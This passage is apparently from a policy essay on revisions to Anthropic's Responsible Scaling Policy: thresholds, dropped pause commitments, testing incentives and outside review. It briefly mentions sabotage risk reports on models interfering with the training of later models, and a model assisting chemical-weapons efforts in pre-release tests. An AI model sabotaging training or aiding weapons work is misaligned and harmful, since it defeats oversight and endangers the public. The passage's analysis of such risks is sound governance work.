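The pressure was weaker at AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, because crossing it would have required relatively little more of Anthropic. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and an "affirmative case". This was a written argument identifying the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

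When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Like the pilot report on Opus 4, these reports cover harm from the model's own actions, such as interfering with the training of later models. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 but published the report anyway, because it considered that assessment too subjective to rely on alone.

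Anthropic did much of what the threshold required without assuming that the model had crossed it. Its report included information that a simple "not crossed" would have left out. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), the 53-page report rated the overall risk of catastrophe as very low but also disclosed that Opus 4.6 had supported efforts towards chemical weapons in tests before its release.

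Writing a voluntary report was a sensible way to handle uncertainty. It took staff time but did not delay the model or inconvenience its users, and it gave outsiders an argument they could examine. A critic could say that Anthropic avoided a formal finding, because the affirmative case would have had to show that the risks were acceptable and the report did not have to. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 altogether in version 3.0. A voluntary report would be much less useful at AI R&D-5, because it could not stop a state from stealing the weights.

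### Dropping the implied promise to pause

Version 2.2 described Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this commitment, which version 3.0 removed, as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the higher thresholds, version 2.2 had required security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, but this is now only an industry recommendation.

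Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic develops such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them are handling such models well. In practice, a company may rarely know enough about its competitors for either promise to apply.

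The old promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a case to the US government for regulation.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give their own views on the new policy. At first they reacted rather negatively, because they thought that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the risks serious. They do not expect the same public reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report saying the risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway.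 They were also concerned that other companies would weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

They became more positive about the change after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the promise than it seemed.

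They also valued the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and its roadmap of safety goals. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for those goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

The new policy makes it less burdensome to declare a threshold crossed, which reduces the pressure Karnofsky described. Anthropic has since declared its automated research threshold met, as we would expect if his argument is right. But this is only one case, and the declaration appeared in a prospectus, so it doesn't show that the company's assessments have generally become more candid. A declaration also protects the public less than it would have under the old rule, if Anthropic would have followed that rule.

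### New wording for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the definition of CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, lists no further changes to the definition.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
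| How much help | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds), so that the team can complete the whole process |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses | The same |

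The new wording makes the threshold easier to cross in two ways and harder in one. It covers less destructive weapons, and it assumes a better-funded team that would need less from the model. But the model now has to substitute for a rare expert, which is considerably more than giving significant help.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, where it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A critic can point out that this closely resembles the old definition, which required a model to significantly help threat actors.

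The resemblance does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's statement about uplift does not specify how much damage the attackers could do.

Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes this explanation and notes that Anthropic made the judgement by itself. Even if Anthropic is right, its explanation covers only past models. A more capable model such as Mythos 5 could cross one version of the threshold and not the other.

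The classification changed the safeguards less than one might expect. Anthropic plans to apply safeguards to a wider set of uses when a model crosses CB-2, and it had already begun doing this. SOCRadar, a cybersecurity company, reports that Anthropic extended Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards beyond a narrow set of questions about weapons out of concern about well-resourced actors. Anthropic would also have to identify the most worrying ways to use a model that crosses CB-2 and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. These steps are far less burdensome than a pause, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid declaring CB-2 crossed than it had with CBRN-4.

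In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion, "with some uncertainty", about Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. One part of it now concerns a doubling in the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if AI normally advanced by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in a year would double the pace. Version 3.4 specifies that the threshold has not been crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress would not be accelerating overall. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Repeated changes are understandable when a concept is this hard to define, but they make it difficult for outsiders to compare one determination with the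 next.

### What a precautionary label requires

When a developer says it is treating a model as dangerous, outsiders may assume that it has accepted every duty that a confirmed crossing would bring. The rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to imposing all of those duties, and the company also had to document the safeguards and reapprove them at least once a year. But it was not entirely clear whether Anthropic had to notify the US government about Opus 4, because that duty applied if a model "requires" more than ASL-2, and the company had not decided whether Opus 4 did.

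OpenAI's framework, which sets duties for models that "reach" a threshold, is less clear. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that wording alone did not establish which safeguards were compulsory and which were voluntary. This ambiguity also matters for regulation. Williams and Freund note that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53. A regulator can hardly check whether a company has followed its framework without knowing what a precautionary label requires.

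If a developer can label a model as having crossed the threshold without taking on the full duties, it can appear cautious while leaving out the safeguards it finds most inconvenient. But requiring the full duties may make developers hesitate to use the label at all. The better rule is probably to require the full safeguards, so that the label keeps its meaning, but let the developer remove them once it publishes good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

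A clear rule is not enough if the developer fails to apply it everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for non-novel weapons as a result. The disclosure came in a Risk Report, which Anthropic's policy requires to describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. Self-reporting can therefore reveal embarrassing failures, but only after the company has found them.

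### Whether thorough testing avoids the pressure

A developer that does not want to find a dangerous ability can lower the scores from upper-bound elicitation by testing less thoroughly, even though scores seem to leave less room for wishful thinking than a judgement that a danger "can't be ruled out". The developer can train the model on the dangerous task for only a short time, give it few attempts, or schedule the study too close to the release for anyone to follow up a worrying result. It can then truthfully report that its researchers did not find the ability.

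Even when everyone acts in good faith, a tight schedule can limit testing, as it limited what METR could suggest for the gpt-oss study.

Having few testers causes a similar problem. Anthropic based its judgement that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 mostly on tests in which people asked the model for strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that these tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

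Suppose a model is dangerous and each expert independently has a 20% chance of finding the evidence. Three experts would all miss it about 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten would all miss it about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A developer that hopes for a reassuring result is therefore much more likely to get one from the smaller group, even if every expert does careful work. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its groups small for this reason, and few people have the necessary expertise.

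An advantage of measurement is that a clear positive result is difficult to explain away. Once a model has produced a working attack on a real browser, as Astra did, there is no point arguing about whether a benchmark was realistic. A developer can also tell an outsider, before testing starts, how much it will spend, how many experts it will use and what score would count as dangerous. Anthropic once made a commitment of this kind when it reserved 1% of compute for elicitation. A fixed share can be the wrong amount, but outsiders can check it much more easily than a promise to match realistic attackers.

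Testing helps only if the developer can accept the result. If finding that a model has crossed the threshold would force the developer to stop work, it will be tempted to test too little, just as a developer that relies on precaution will be tempted to say that the danger is ruled out. Switching from one course to the other does not solve this problem.

### Outside review

The most direct remedy is to have someone else check the developer's conclusion. METR did this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR saw some unpublished Anthropic material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

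METR reviewed the August report more favourably, although it had doubts about the early-warning threshold. According to rud.is, Anthropic had become noticeably less confident about this risk by August because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The declaration in Anthropic's prospectus followed METR's second review within days. The timing does not show that METR caused it, but both reviews drew public attention to weaknesses in the company's case.

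Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the conclusion. Anthropic then gives the reviewer a nearly complete version of the report and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, since that could make them reluctant to criticise.

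Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to hold Anthropic accountable, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer. It did not request one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points this out and urges the Trust to request one next time. Williams and Freund had already complained that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work. Anthropic says that there are no well-established organisations to do these reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by committing to work with them.

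Even when a review is compulsory, the reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release, and most of its evidence comes from the developer. It can notice that three experts are too few without knowing what a larger group would have found. Outside evaluators who run their own tests could find out, if they had a version of the model without refusals and enough time to train it. This would address under-testing more directly than reviewing the written argument, but it would also give more people access to a dangerous version of the model, so the evaluators would need strong security.

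Reviewers could also make it harder to change a threshold at a convenient moment. Obsolete argues that a company should clearly flag any change important enough to involve the Trust. A stronger rule would require the developer to assess its next model under both the old and new wording. If Mythos 5 fell below CB-2 under both, the timing of version 3.3 would hardly matter.

Making the consequences of crossing a threshold more gradual would also reduce the pressure. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for automated research that would be easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards. The sabotage reports worked in much the same way. Smaller steps would give a developer less reason to deny that it had reached the next one, and more time to prepare for the most demanding. But if a model is dangerous enough to need protection from states, a developer that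 has completed only the less demanding steps is still not protecting it adequately.

A company acting alone may be unable to take that final step without losing its position to less careful rivals. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. A rule covering every frontier developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of admitting that a model is dangerous. The developer would still have an interest in releasing the model, so regulators would still need evidence from someone else.
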